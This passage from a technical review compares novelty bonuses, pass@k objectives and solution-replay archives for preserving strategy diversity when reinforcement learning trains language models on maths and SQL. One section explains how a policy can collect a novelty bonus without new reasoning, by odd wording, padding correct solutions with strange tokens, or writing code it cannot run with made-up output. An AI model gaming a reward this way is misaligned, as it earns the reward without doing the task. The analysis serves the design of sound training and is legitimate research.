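A novelty bonus needs a good definition of what counts as new, which is harder to find for reasoning than for red teaming. Hong and colleagues compared short attack prompts by shared word sequences and by embeddings. A solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, most of them routine steps, so similarity in wording is an unreliable guide to whether two solutions use the same strategy. Researchers have based bonuses on counts of embeddings, final answers and familiar stretches of text, and on how unexpected a solution is under the model. The bonuses that worked mostly raised accuracy with one answer per problem by one to three percentage points. Their effect on coverage over many samples is less clear.

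### Embeddings of whole solutions

The closest copy of the red-teaming embedding reward failed in a pilot experiment. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tested it in *CDE* while developing a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration. They represented each solution as one vector, built from the model's hidden states for its tokens. Classical count-based methods for vectors must invert a large matrix, which is too slow here, so they used SimHash, which draws a set of random directions and records whether a vector points along or against each one. The resulting signs assign the solution to a cell, and its reward includes a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of solutions that have landed in the cell so far.

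Two vectors that are $\theta$ degrees apart get different signs on a given direction with probability $\theta/180$. With 16 directions, solutions 60 degrees apart share a cell about 0.15% of the time, and solutions 10 degrees apart share one about 40% of the time. The method therefore needs different lines of reasoning to produce vectors that are far apart in angle. In the pilot, the vectors were too close together, and most solutions fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones. If all eight rollouts for a problem land in a cell with 10,000 earlier visits, they get nearly the same bonus, so almost none of it remains after GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

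This is the clearest case of a red-teaming idea failing to transfer directly, but it is limited evidence against the idea. Dai and colleagues used the model's own hidden states, while Hong and colleagues used an embedding model trained to separate meanings. Hashing also discards small distances that a direct comparison would keep. The pilot gives no accuracy figures, so nobody knows how much a better embedding would have helped.

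Two later methods compare the meanings of solutions within a group, so they need no count across training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, which trains a classifier to detect whether two responses are substantially the same. It multiplies the diversity score by the quality reward, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero gets no bonus for being unusual. *SetPO* (2026) credits each rollout with the variety that the group would lose without it. If seven solutions in a group use pairing and one uses squaring, removing the squaring solution eliminates a whole strategy, while removing one of the seven loses almost no variety. Both methods rely on a learned measure of similarity, whose errors a model can exploit.

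### The model's own surprise

After the pilot, Dai and colleagues turned to a signal that needs no stored solutions. For a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, they measure the policy's surprise at its own output:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

This is the logarithm of perplexity. A response scores about 0.11 if its tokens typically had a probability of 0.9, and about 0.29 if they typically had a probability of 0.75.

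Apart from the division by length, Dai and colleagues' "curiosity" bonus has the same formula as the entropy bonus in Hong and colleagues' red-teaming objective. Unlike the novelty rewards that the name suggests, that entropy bonus doesn't take past outputs into account, and it did little for variety on its own. Dai and colleagues distinguish their bonus from the usual token-level entropy bonus, which depends on the full distribution over next tokens and is the same whichever token the model picks. Theirs is lower when the model picks a likely token, so a confident mistake gets a smaller bonus than a hesitant one.

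They cap the bonus relative to the reward $r$, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

In the experiments, $\kappa$ was 3, $\alpha$ was 1, and the weight $\omega_t$ fell during training. At a weight of 1, a correct answer receives a reward between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong answer receives one between −1 and −0.67, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

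A theorem describes the bonus's effect under an idealized update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta \tilde r}$ and rescales. Among correct answers, the update favors those with higher surprise. If a correct solution by squaring has a surprise of 0.29 and one by pairing has 0.11, one update with $\eta$ = 1 makes squaring about 20% more likely relative to pairing. Among wrong answers, the confident ones lose the most probability and the unusual ones the least. Both results follow almost immediately from the form of the bonus, and they apply equally to unusual wording and unusual strategies.

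The theorem also leaves out GRPO's scaling, which the formula applies after the bonus. In a group of eight wrong rollouts, scaling can therefore give the most surprising one a large positive advantage. The update then makes that rollout more likely, even though the cap keeps its reward negative.

Dai and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 competition problems for 300 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Compared with plain GRPO, the bonus raised pass@1 from 20.8% to 23.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 21.0% to 23.5% on the 2025 AIME. The abstract rounds these gains to about three points. Each AIME has 30 problems, so a 2.5-point gain means solving an average of 0.75 more problems per attempt. Pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 39.2% to 42.5% on the 2025 AIME. On MATH, where GRPO already scored 87.3%, the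 gain was 0.4 points.

These gains are close to the noise. The paper does not report how many random seeds it used, and its two main tables give different results for what appear to be the same runs. For example, pass@16 with the bonus on the 2025 AIME is 42.5% in one table and 40.3% in the other. The results also provide little evidence about whether the bonus preserves the base model's variety. The base model's pass@16 on the 2024 AIME was only 8.4%, so every trained version scores far higher, and the paper tests no larger $k$.

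The gain depended on how the bonus was scheduled. With a bonus that kept its full weight throughout training, average accuracy over the four tests was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus, and pass@16 was lower than plain GRPO's on all three tests for which the paper reports it. Gradual decay gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the shape of the curve, and full weight followed by a sudden drop gave 50.6%. These results fit the theoretical prediction that a lasting bonus distorts the final policy. They also make the schedule another setting that developers have to tune.

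Early in plain GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap closed as training went on. Adding the bonus had the side effect of preserving the gap, which may be useful because methods that choose among sampled answers by confidence need it.

### Disagreement between critics

Dai and colleagues built a second bonus on PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the final reward from a partial solution. They gave the critic several output heads and trained each on a random share of the rollouts. Heads trained on plenty of similar text should make similar predictions, so the standard deviation of their predictions can measure how unfamiliar a text is. The policy gets a bonus for generating text where the predictions differ, up to a third of the size of the advantage.

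A second theorem connects this to counting. It assumes that expected reward is a linear function of known features $\phi$. As the data grow, the disagreement then approaches

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}}\;\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of rollouts that each head trains on, $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards, and $\Lambda$ summarizes the features seen so far. If every situation has a feature of its own, the last factor is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits, the classical count-based bonus. The measurements agree with this in outline. Disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training problems than on two unfamiliar sets.

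However, the theorem explains the results poorly. At $\zeta = 1$, every head sees all the data, so the formula gives zero and the heads could disagree only because their starting weights differ. Yet PPO with four heads at $\zeta = 1$ averaged 48.5% over the four tests, compared with 48.6% for 16 heads at $\zeta = 0.5$ and 46.5% for ordinary PPO. The method also averages the heads' predictions when it computes advantages, which could improve training without any exploration by giving a better estimate of value. Dai and colleagues did not test the averaging without the bonus.

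The pass@16 results are erratic. On the 2024 AIME, eight heads raised pass@16 from 36.0% to 46.4%, while four heads reached only 35.5%. On the 2025 AIME, four heads did best, at 45.5%, and eight reached 37.1%. If the number of heads had a real effect, it would probably not reverse between two tests of the same kind.

### Surprise measured against a frozen model

Averaging surprise over all tokens can hide the few choices that decide how a solution goes. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found that average surprise hardly differed between rollouts of about 25,000 tokens for the same puzzle. They therefore averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens, which made the differences between rollouts 10 to 15 times as large. They also measured surprise under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This keeps the target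 fixed during training, whereas under the current policy a strategy stops looking surprising as the policy learns it.

Only correct rollouts get the bonus. If $s$ is a rollout's surprise score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the correct rollouts for that puzzle, a correct rollout's reward becomes

$$R + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

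Suppose three rollouts are correct, with scores of 2.0, 2.0 and 3.5. The unusual one gains 0.14, and the other two lose 0.07 each. The bonus can favour a rare correct strategy over a common one, but it has no effect when only one rollout is correct.

The experiment also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics, which neither training stage included. The model first learned from another model's solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, then trained on the puzzles with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The tests used 32 samples per problem, and the results below are percentages.

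| | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After learning from puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Plain GSPO | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| GSPO with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The bonus added seven points to pass@32 on the hardest test, OlymMATH-Hard, and little or nothing to pass@1. One would expect this pattern from a method that preserves alternatives. The seven-point gain is uncertain, however. Of the test's 100 problems, the bonus version alone solved 16, plain GSPO alone solved nine, and both solved the same 20. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. Only 24 of the bonus version's 512 attempts at its 16 extra problems succeeded, so another round of sampling could change which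 problems count as solved. The comparison uses one run of each kind, and the headline result comes from the checkpoint that did best on mathematics.

On the puzzles themselves, the bonus version did worse than plain GSPO on two of the four and better on the other two. It solved 46.0% of the bridge-building test cases at the first attempt, compared with 79.5% for plain GSPO. On the other puzzle where it did worse, the result fell from 57.0% to 47.0%.

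To find out what the bonus preserved, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each passage of a solution by its function, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, plain GSPO cut hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the figures were 1.2 and 0.41. This is some of the best evidence that a novelty bonus can change what a model does as well as how it words things, although the labels describe types of step rather than whole strategies.

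These restored steps are a doubtful explanation for the extra problems solved. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, the model proposed an idea and then abandoned it in three of the 24 successful solutions and eight of the 488 failures. This behavior was about eight times as common among the successes, but 21 of the 24 successes did not include it.

Maniparambil and colleagues compared the frozen-reference bonus with entropy bonuses only in a smaller pilot, which used two kinds of puzzle and shorter responses. An ordinary entropy bonus and the frozen-reference bonus both reached a best pass@32 of 28.0%. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the frozen-reference run remained stable through step 20. Two variants that add entropy to the advantage reached only 17.0% and 14.0%, below the run with no bonus.

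### Final answers

Song and colleagues base their bonuses on counts of final answers, which avoids the difficulty of comparing long texts. In the simplest version, a rollout's advantage rises by $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given the same answer to that problem. The weight $c$ was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model.

This version solved more training problems than plain GRPO but did not reliably improve test results. This may be partly because the bonus is always positive, even for wrong answers the model has given many times. On a problem the model has never solved, the bonus is the only training signal, and it slightly reinforces these repeated mistakes.

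A baseline turns the bonus into a penalty for overused answers. With a constant baseline $b_0$, the extra term becomes

$$c\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N} - b_0\right)$$

With $b_0$ = 0.5, the signal is +0.5$c$ on an answer's first visit, zero on the fourth and negative after that, reaching −0.4$c$ on the 100th. On the easier training set, Song and colleagues used $b_0$ = 1, which makes the signal zero on the first visit and negative on every later one, so the method that helped there only penalized repetition.

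Another baseline tested was the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group. Unlike the constant baseline, it can encourage a wrong answer that the checker has already rejected many times. For example, if seven rollouts give a wrong answer seen 100 times and one gives a wrong answer seen 25 times, the latter has a bonus of 0.2 against an average of 0.1 for the others, so it gets a positive signal. The constant baseline discourages both answers.

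With both baselines, Song and colleagues switch the bonus off for groups in which all eight rollouts are correct. GRPO's advantages are zero in these groups, and the correct answer has usually come up many times, so the penalty would push the model away from it.

Subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged, so the benefit presumably comes from the small number of samples in each group. With the constant subtracted, a batch that happens to contain eight copies of an old mistake pushes the model away from that mistake instead of towards it.

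The batch bonus penalizes each rollout in proportion to the number of other rollouts in its group with the same final answer. If four rollouts in a group of eight give the same answer, each loses $3c/8$, where $c$ scales the penalty, while a rollout with a unique answer loses nothing. A version that instead rewarded unique answers gave no meaningful improvement.

Song and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on each of their two problem sets, one easier and one harder, with three seeds per combination. They tested the models on MATH-500, AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The table shows the test results, in percent, averaged over the four combinations.

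| | Pass@1, best checkpoint | Pass@1, end of training | Pass@32, best checkpoint | Pass@32, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30.9 | 29.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Count bonus | 30.7 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 49.4 |
| Count bonus, group baseline | 31.4 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| Count bonus, constant baseline | 32.5 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Batch bonus | 31.8 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

The constant baseline gave the best average pass@1, 1.6 points above GRPO at the best checkpoint and 2.2 points above it at the end of training. The simple count bonus helped Llama at the end of training but lowered Qwen's pass@1 on both training sets. These are the best-replicated results for any bonus in this section, and they support a modest gain in accuracy.

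The pass@32 columns support a different conclusion, that the bonuses mainly slowed a decline in coverage and did not raise its peak. All five methods reach about 55% at their best checkpoints. All of them then lose coverage as training continues, and the batch bonus loses the least. Stopping plain GRPO early would therefore have kept more coverage than training with any of the bonuses to the end. However, choosing checkpoints by test score inflates every method's peak, and the best checkpoint for pass@32 may have poor pass@1.

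The two kinds of exploration differed roughly as expected from theory. The count bonus with a constant baseline solved more training problems and found more different answers over all of training, while the batch bonus gave the final model better pass@32. In groups of eight on unsolved problems, the batch-trained Qwen model gave an average of 5.4 different answers, against 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the count bonus. On solved problems, all three gave about 2.3. The batch bonus also raised token entropy mostly in incorrect solutions. The extra variety was therefore mostly in wrong answers to problems the model could not yet solve. This may help the model find a correct answer eventually, but it does not show that the model kept several methods for the problems it could solve.

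Song and colleagues came closer to testing whether a bonus finds something new by collecting 996 training problems that the Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. Models trained with the count or batch bonus solved more of these problems during training than models trained with plain GRPO, and the advantage was larger than on the easier sets. The original model may still have been able to solve some of them, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 512 attempts 60% of the time. Training on these problems did not meaningfully improve test results with any method, so the models apparently learned little from the extra correct answers that they could use on other problems.

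### Learned counts of familiar text

Exact counts are useless for reasoning steps, because a model almost never writes the same long text twice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate the counts with a neural network that can recognize similar text. Each time the network meets a stretch of text, it has to predict the results of 20 fresh coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1. It cannot know them, so the best it can do is to predict the average of the flips it has seen for that text. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After four visits, the average of the squares is 1/4, and after $N$ visits it is $1/N$. For a text state $s$ and $d$ coins, the network's output $f(s)$ gives the estimate

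$$\frac{1}{N(s)} \approx \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert f(s)\rVert^2$$

The network acts as a compressed memory of past text. It is a second copy of the language model with a small extra layer. Like the failed hashing pilot, it uses hidden states, but it trains on them and scores every token in its context instead of reducing a solution to one fixed vector.

Zhang and colleagues justify their bonus with the uncertainty Bellman equation, a rule for adding up uncertainty over a sequence of steps. For a language model, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so only uncertainty about rewards remains. The rule adds the variances and takes the square root at the end. If each of 10,000 steps has a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is 100, whereas adding the square roots would give 10,000. Taking the root last prevents long solutions from earning enormous bonuses. The final algorithm departs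 from the rule by dividing the sum by the solution's length before taking the root.

The passages with the highest raw scores, which the bonus would have encouraged, included unusual lines of reasoning and mathematical terms, but also Python code that the model could not run, along with its supposed output. Zhang and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring tokens in each response, drop isolated ones, and exclude code, pointless repetition and rare characters.

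They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 or so problems as Dai and colleagues. The bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy from 11.2% to 13.4% on the 2025 AIME and from 28.7% to 29.6% on the 2024 AIME. With DAPO as the baseline, the gains were 1.9 and 3.3 points, respectively.

This experiment also compares a model trained with a novelty bonus to the base model at large $k$. With 256 samples per problem, the base model solved 16 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, GRPO solved 15 and GRPO with the bonus solved 18. On the 2024 test, the base model solved 21, GRPO 23 and GRPO with the bonus 24. The bonus version solved more problems than the base model on both tests, but only two or three more. On two of the three easier sets, the bonus slightly lowered GRPO's pass@16.

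A test on database queries was less favourable. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL on one collection of databases and tested it on another, Spider. The results are percentages.

| | First answer | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.0 | 94.6 |
| GRPO | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| GRPO with the count bonus | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| DAPO | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| DAPO with the count bonus | 77.3 | 88.5 |

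GRPO lowered pass@16 by 11.7 points relative to the base model, and adding the bonus recovered 2.7 of those points. Switching to DAPO without a bonus recovered more. In this experiment, the bonus clearly helped with the first answer but left most of the narrowing in place.

### How models can earn a bonus without new reasoning

A policy can earn any of these bonuses by changing something other than its strategy, which is why Song and colleagues leave the answer's tokens out of the update. Odd wording is enough to earn a bonus that measures surprise. The cap and the falling weight in Dai and colleagues' method limit the bonus for odd wording, but neither separates odd wording from a new idea.

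Giving the bonus only to correct rollouts stops a model from earning it with unusual errors, but the model can still pad a correct solution with unusual text. A 25,000-token solution can easily include 100 strange tokens, and the frozen-reference bonus depends only on those. Clipping limits the reward for such padding to 0.2. The return of backtracking in the experiment suggests that the model did not rely on padding alone. Zhang and colleagues' filters address the problem more directly by acting on the text itself, but someone has to anticipate each kind of filler. Their ban on code would be unsuitable for tasks where the model can run code.

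Some of these guards remove the bonus where it could matter most. Zhang and colleagues let the bonus raise an advantage by at most a fixed proportion of its original size. If the limit is 20%, an advantage of +1.73 can rise to at most 2.08, and one of −0.58 to at most −0.46. An advantage of zero stays at zero, so a group in which every answer fails still provides no training signal. The next table shows what the formulas imply for groups in which plain GRPO has no signal.

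| Bonus | All eight rollouts wrong | All eight rollouts right |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, capped | Favours the most surprising errors | Favours the most surprising solutions |
| Frozen reference, correct rollouts only | No effect | Favours the most surprising solutions |
| Answer counts, constant baseline | Favours rare answers, penalizes common ones | Switched off |
| Learned counts, capped advantage | No effect | No effect |

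Of the four bonuses, only the perplexity and answer-count bonuses can guide a search on problems that the model never solves. The frozen-reference bonus is suited to preserving rare solutions on problems that the model solves easily. The learned-count bonus can only adjust the updates that GRPO already makes, so its gains can't come from a signal on groups where every attempt failed, even though its theory is about searching for rare rewards.

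### Optimizing pass@k directly

A developer who cares about coverage can also make pass@k the training objective, which rewards a set of $k$ answers if at least one is correct and doesn't require a definition of novelty. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) proposed this in *Pass@k Policy Optimization*, and *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) takes a similar approach.

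In the group of eight with two correct rollouts, each rollout's reward is the fraction of the possible sets of four containing it that include at least one correct rollout. A correct rollout therefore gets a reward of 1. A wrong rollout is in 35 sets, 25 of which include a correct one, so its reward is 0.71. The average reward is 0.79, which is the group's pass@4. Wrong answers are now penalized much less, so training discourages risky attempts less. If six of the eight rollouts are correct, every set of four includes a correct one, so all the rewards are equal and training on that problem stops.

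The gradient shows the same effect. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

For a single problem, the objective's gradient therefore has the same direction as in ordinary training and differs only in size. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or MaxRL, maximizes $\log p$ instead. Its gradient is $\nabla p / p$, which equals the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, each divided by its $k$. MaxRL therefore covers all values of $k$ and keeps some signal on problems that the model usually solves. The table gives the factor by which each objective multiplies $\nabla p$. The factor for GRPO is an approximation for large groups.

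| Success rate | GRPO | Pass@8 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives more weight to a problem solved 90% of the time than to one solved half the time. Pass@8 gives the easier problem almost no weight, and MaxRL gives it about half as much weight as the harder one. Weaker updates on solved problems should slow the loss of rare strategies, much as Plyusov and colleagues' correction does. They may also reduce how much training on solved problems harms performance on unsolved ones.

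Neither objective gives extra credit for a second strategy. Once pairing solves the odd-number problem reliably, pass@8 doesn't reward the model for keeping squaring, though it puts little pressure on the model to drop it either. Both objectives also give no training signal when every rollout fails. At a 1% success rate, groups of eight can't reach MaxRL's ideal factor of 100, because most of them contain no correct answer. A bonus for rare answers can provide a signal in those groups, and a bonus for rare correct solutions can favour squaring over pairing. However, an objective based on pass@k needs no measure of similarity, no memory and no defence against decorated text. None of the four bonus experiments above included such an objective among its full-scale baselines, so their gains over GRPO don't show that a novelty bonus is the better way to get coverage.

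## Training experiments with archives of solutions and problems

An archive stores solutions outside the policy, so it can bring back a strategy that the policy has stopped producing, which a novelty bonus can't do. EliteReplay stores varied correct solutions and keeps training the policy on them. DéjàQ stores varied problems for the policy to practise on, and ThetaEvolve stores programs that the policy tries to improve while it trains. Of the three, only EliteReplay includes experiments that count the strategies the finished model can use.

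### Building an archive of correct queries

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) study text-to-SQL in *ELITEREPLAY*. The model reads a question and a description of a database, then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. A program runs this query and a reference query and compares their results. Many questions have several correct queries. For example, a query can find suppliers without orders by listing the suppliers that have orders and excluding them, or by matching every supplier to its orders and keeping the suppliers without a match.

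The search for solutions comes before training. The frozen base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, writes eight queries for each of 1,000 training questions. A larger model, the labeler, studies the correct ones and draws up a list of 24 general approaches. A query's descriptor combines its approach with structural features that a program can read off, such as whether it contains a subquery. Each question has its own grid, and the search makes 64 more attempts at each question:

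1. The search picks an approach that could work for the question, favouring those not yet in the grid.
2. It picks a stored query as the parent, preferably one with a different approach.
3. The base model reads the question, the approach and the parent, and writes a new query.
4. If the query is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. It stays there if the cell is empty or the current occupant is longer.

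The last step avoids a weakness of Rainbow Teaming, which never checked whether a rewritten prompt had the intended style.

The first 8,000 queries filled 1,132 cells, and all 72,000 filled 2,708, an average of fewer than three cells per question. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 of the stored queries, covering 780 questions, for training. The search takes a lot of compute relative to the training run, which generates only 102,400 rollouts.

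### Replay during training

The policy then trains with GRPO on 5,000 questions, including the 1,000 from the search. At each step it also trains on a batch $\mathcal{E}$ of 128 stored solutions, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ a stored solution and $|y|$ its length in tokens. The total loss is 0.95 times the GRPO loss plus 0.05 times the replay loss. If the typical token of a stored solution falls in probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the replay loss on that solution rises from 0.22 to 0.69, and the pull back towards it grows. This works even if the policy never samples the solution any more. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back, but towards everything the base model did, including its mistakes.

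Batches sample evenly across questions and cells, so a question with many stored solutions doesn't dominate. The exact weight of 0.05 is not critical. Raising the weight from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered pass@1 from 53.4% to 50.3%, while pass@128 stayed between 73.1% and 74.8%.

### Counting distinct correct strategies

To measure variety, Moussa and colleagues extend the pass@k estimator. If $c_s$ of a question's $n$ samples are correct and use strategy $s$, the expected number of distinct correct strategies among $k$ samples is

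$$U@k = \sum_s \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

averaged over questions. Suppose a model answers the odd-number problem eight times, with five correct solutions by pairing, one by squaring and two wrong answers. Any four of the eight samples must include a solution by pairing, and half of the possible sets of four include the one by squaring. U@4 is therefore 1.5. If all six correct solutions used pairing, U@4 would be 1, while pass@4 is 1 in both cases. For SQL, a program determines the strategy from the query's parse tree, which represents its grammatical structure.

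The comparison includes GRPO, MaxRL, SetPO (which rewards each rollout for the variety it adds to its group) and DPH-F. DPH-F uses GRPO on most questions, but on those that the base model already solves reliably, it trains the policy to stay close to the base model's answers. Only 301 of the 5,000 training questions were solved that reliably. The test sets were BIRD (the source of the training questions), Spider (which has different databases), MATH-500 and AmbiQT (a set of ambiguous database questions). All figures except the strategy counts are percentages.

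| | Base model | Other four methods | EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, pass@1 | 25.3 | 52–56 | 52.5 |
| BIRD, pass@128 | 73.6 | MaxRL 73.7, others 68–69 | 74.8 |
| BIRD, U@128 | – | GRPO 3.0, MaxRL 6.2 | 9.1 |
| BIRD, strategies retained | – | 34–39 | 62 |
| Spider, pass@1 | – | up to 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Spider, pass@128 | – | up to 86.9 | 93.2 |
| Spider, U@128 | – | up to 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Spider, strategies retained | – | 30–37 | 60 |
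| MATH-500, pass@1 | 28.3 | 25–27 for three of them | 35.5 |
| AmbiQT, both readings in 128 samples | 37.0 | GRPO 4.2, best 14.2 | 27.0 |

MaxRL and EliteReplay have almost the same pass@128 on BIRD, and with 1,534 questions a gap of one point could easily be due to chance. But EliteReplay finds about three more strategies per question. The trained models also have similar pass@1, so being right more often doesn't explain why any of them would have a much higher strategy count.

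The base model is right only half as often, which puts it at a disadvantage in U@k. Retention partly avoids this by measuring how many of the base model's own correct strategies remain after training. EliteReplay's 62% may be closer to full retention than it looks, because a strategy that the base model uses once in 128 attempts on average would appear in a fresh set of 128 samples from the same model only about 63% of the time.

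AmbiQT shows why a user might care about variety. A question about the average earnings of poker players can be read as a request to average individual earnings or to look up a stored average. Within 128 samples, plain GRPO covers both readings for only 4.2% of questions. EliteReplay covers both for 27.0%, still ten points below the base model.

The gain on MATH-500 is harder to explain, because no training question was about mathematics. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay acts as rehearsal and limits forgetting. That could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose seven points above the base model's.

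In some of the printed examples, the other methods settled on an approach that the base model had rarely used. This fits Lochab and colleagues' finding that chance in the early samples can decide which strategy comes to dominate.

### Separating the archive from replay

Unlike GRPO, EliteReplay replays stored solutions and chooses them by quality-diversity search. To separate the effects of these two differences, Moussa and colleagues built a second store from ordinary samples of the base model. They generated 72,000 queries for each store and kept 1,500 for replay. The table gives the results on BIRD.

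| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |

Replaying ordinary samples gives all of the gain in coverage and most of the gain in the number of strategies. EliteReplay finds 6.1 more strategies per question than GRPO. Ordinary replay accounts for 4.4 of them and the quality-diversity search for the other 1.7. Even ordinary replay finds more strategies than MaxRL, so the headline comparisons with other methods mainly show the value of replay.

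The search does make the stored solutions more varied. Among questions with at least two solutions in each store, a random pair of solutions used different strategies 66% of the time in the archive and 46% of the time in the ordinary store. The archive also clearly improved coverage when Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on each store without reinforcement learning. The model trained on the archive reached a pass@128 of 74.6%, eight or nine points above the one trained on the ordinary store. But its pass@1 was at most 37%, so it was much less reliable than EliteReplay.

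Timing matters even more. When the model learned the archive first and then trained with plain GRPO, its final strategy count was the same as if it had never seen the archive. This would be expected if the updates themselves favour some strategies over others, since a varied starting point doesn't remove that bias.

EliteReplay mainly preserves variety. Its search does some exploring, because it prompts the base model for approaches the model might rarely try on its own, and replay then trains the policy to use them without being prompted. But the archive is fixed and contains only the base model's solutions, so it can't store discoveries made during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) keeps a growing store by running a tree search during training and saving correct solutions to problems that the policy still fails too often. That store is meant to keep solutions to hard problems available, so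 it has no grid to hold different strategies for the same problem.

The evidence for EliteReplay comes from one model with four billion parameters, trained on one kind of task, and Moussa and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They report no results from repeated runs, so the difference of 1.7 strategies could depend partly on the random seed.

### Replaying only what the policy is losing

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, apply replay to mathematics and ask when it is needed. They first simulate a policy with two groups of equally rewarded answers. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that a batch of rollouts would include fewer than one of its answers on average. The rare group recovered within the next 200 updates in 2.6% of those cases.

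Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR) draws 128 solutions from the base model for each of 7,500 problems and discards the wrong ones. An embedding model turns the correct solutions into vectors. TAR starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen, until it has three.

TAR replays a stored solution only if the policy has become less likely to produce it than the base model was. For each token $t$ of the solution, let $\rho_t$ be its current probability divided by its probability under the base model. The token's weight in the replay loss is

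$$w_t = \max(1 - \rho_t,\; 0)$$

A token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 gets a weight of 0.5, and one that has become more likely gets zero. The whole solution gets a similar weight, based on the geometric mean of its tokens' probability ratios. This weight is 0.1 if the tokens have kept 90% of their probability on this average, and 0.6 if they have kept 40%.

Li and colleagues trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average scores in percent.

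| | Pass@1, 0.5B | Pass@8, 0.5B | Pass@1, 1.5B | Pass@8, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| TAR | 24.9 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 61.1 |

AMC23 has only 40 problems but counts heavily in the averages. Without it, TAR's lead over GRPO in pass@8 shrinks to about 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. The larger model's gain in pass@1 shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.9. These results support a modest gain in accuracy for one of the two models, but hardly any gain in coverage. Eight samples are also too few to show much about rare solutions.

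By another measure, TAR did prevent forgetting. Li and colleagues counted a base-model solution as forgotten if training made it at least ten times less likely. Models trained with TAR forgot at most 4% of correct solutions, including solutions to problems outside the training set, while models trained with GRPO forgot far more. Constant replay prevented forgetting about as well as TAR. In the larger model, it also kept slightly more variety by the embedding measure, but accuracy was lower.

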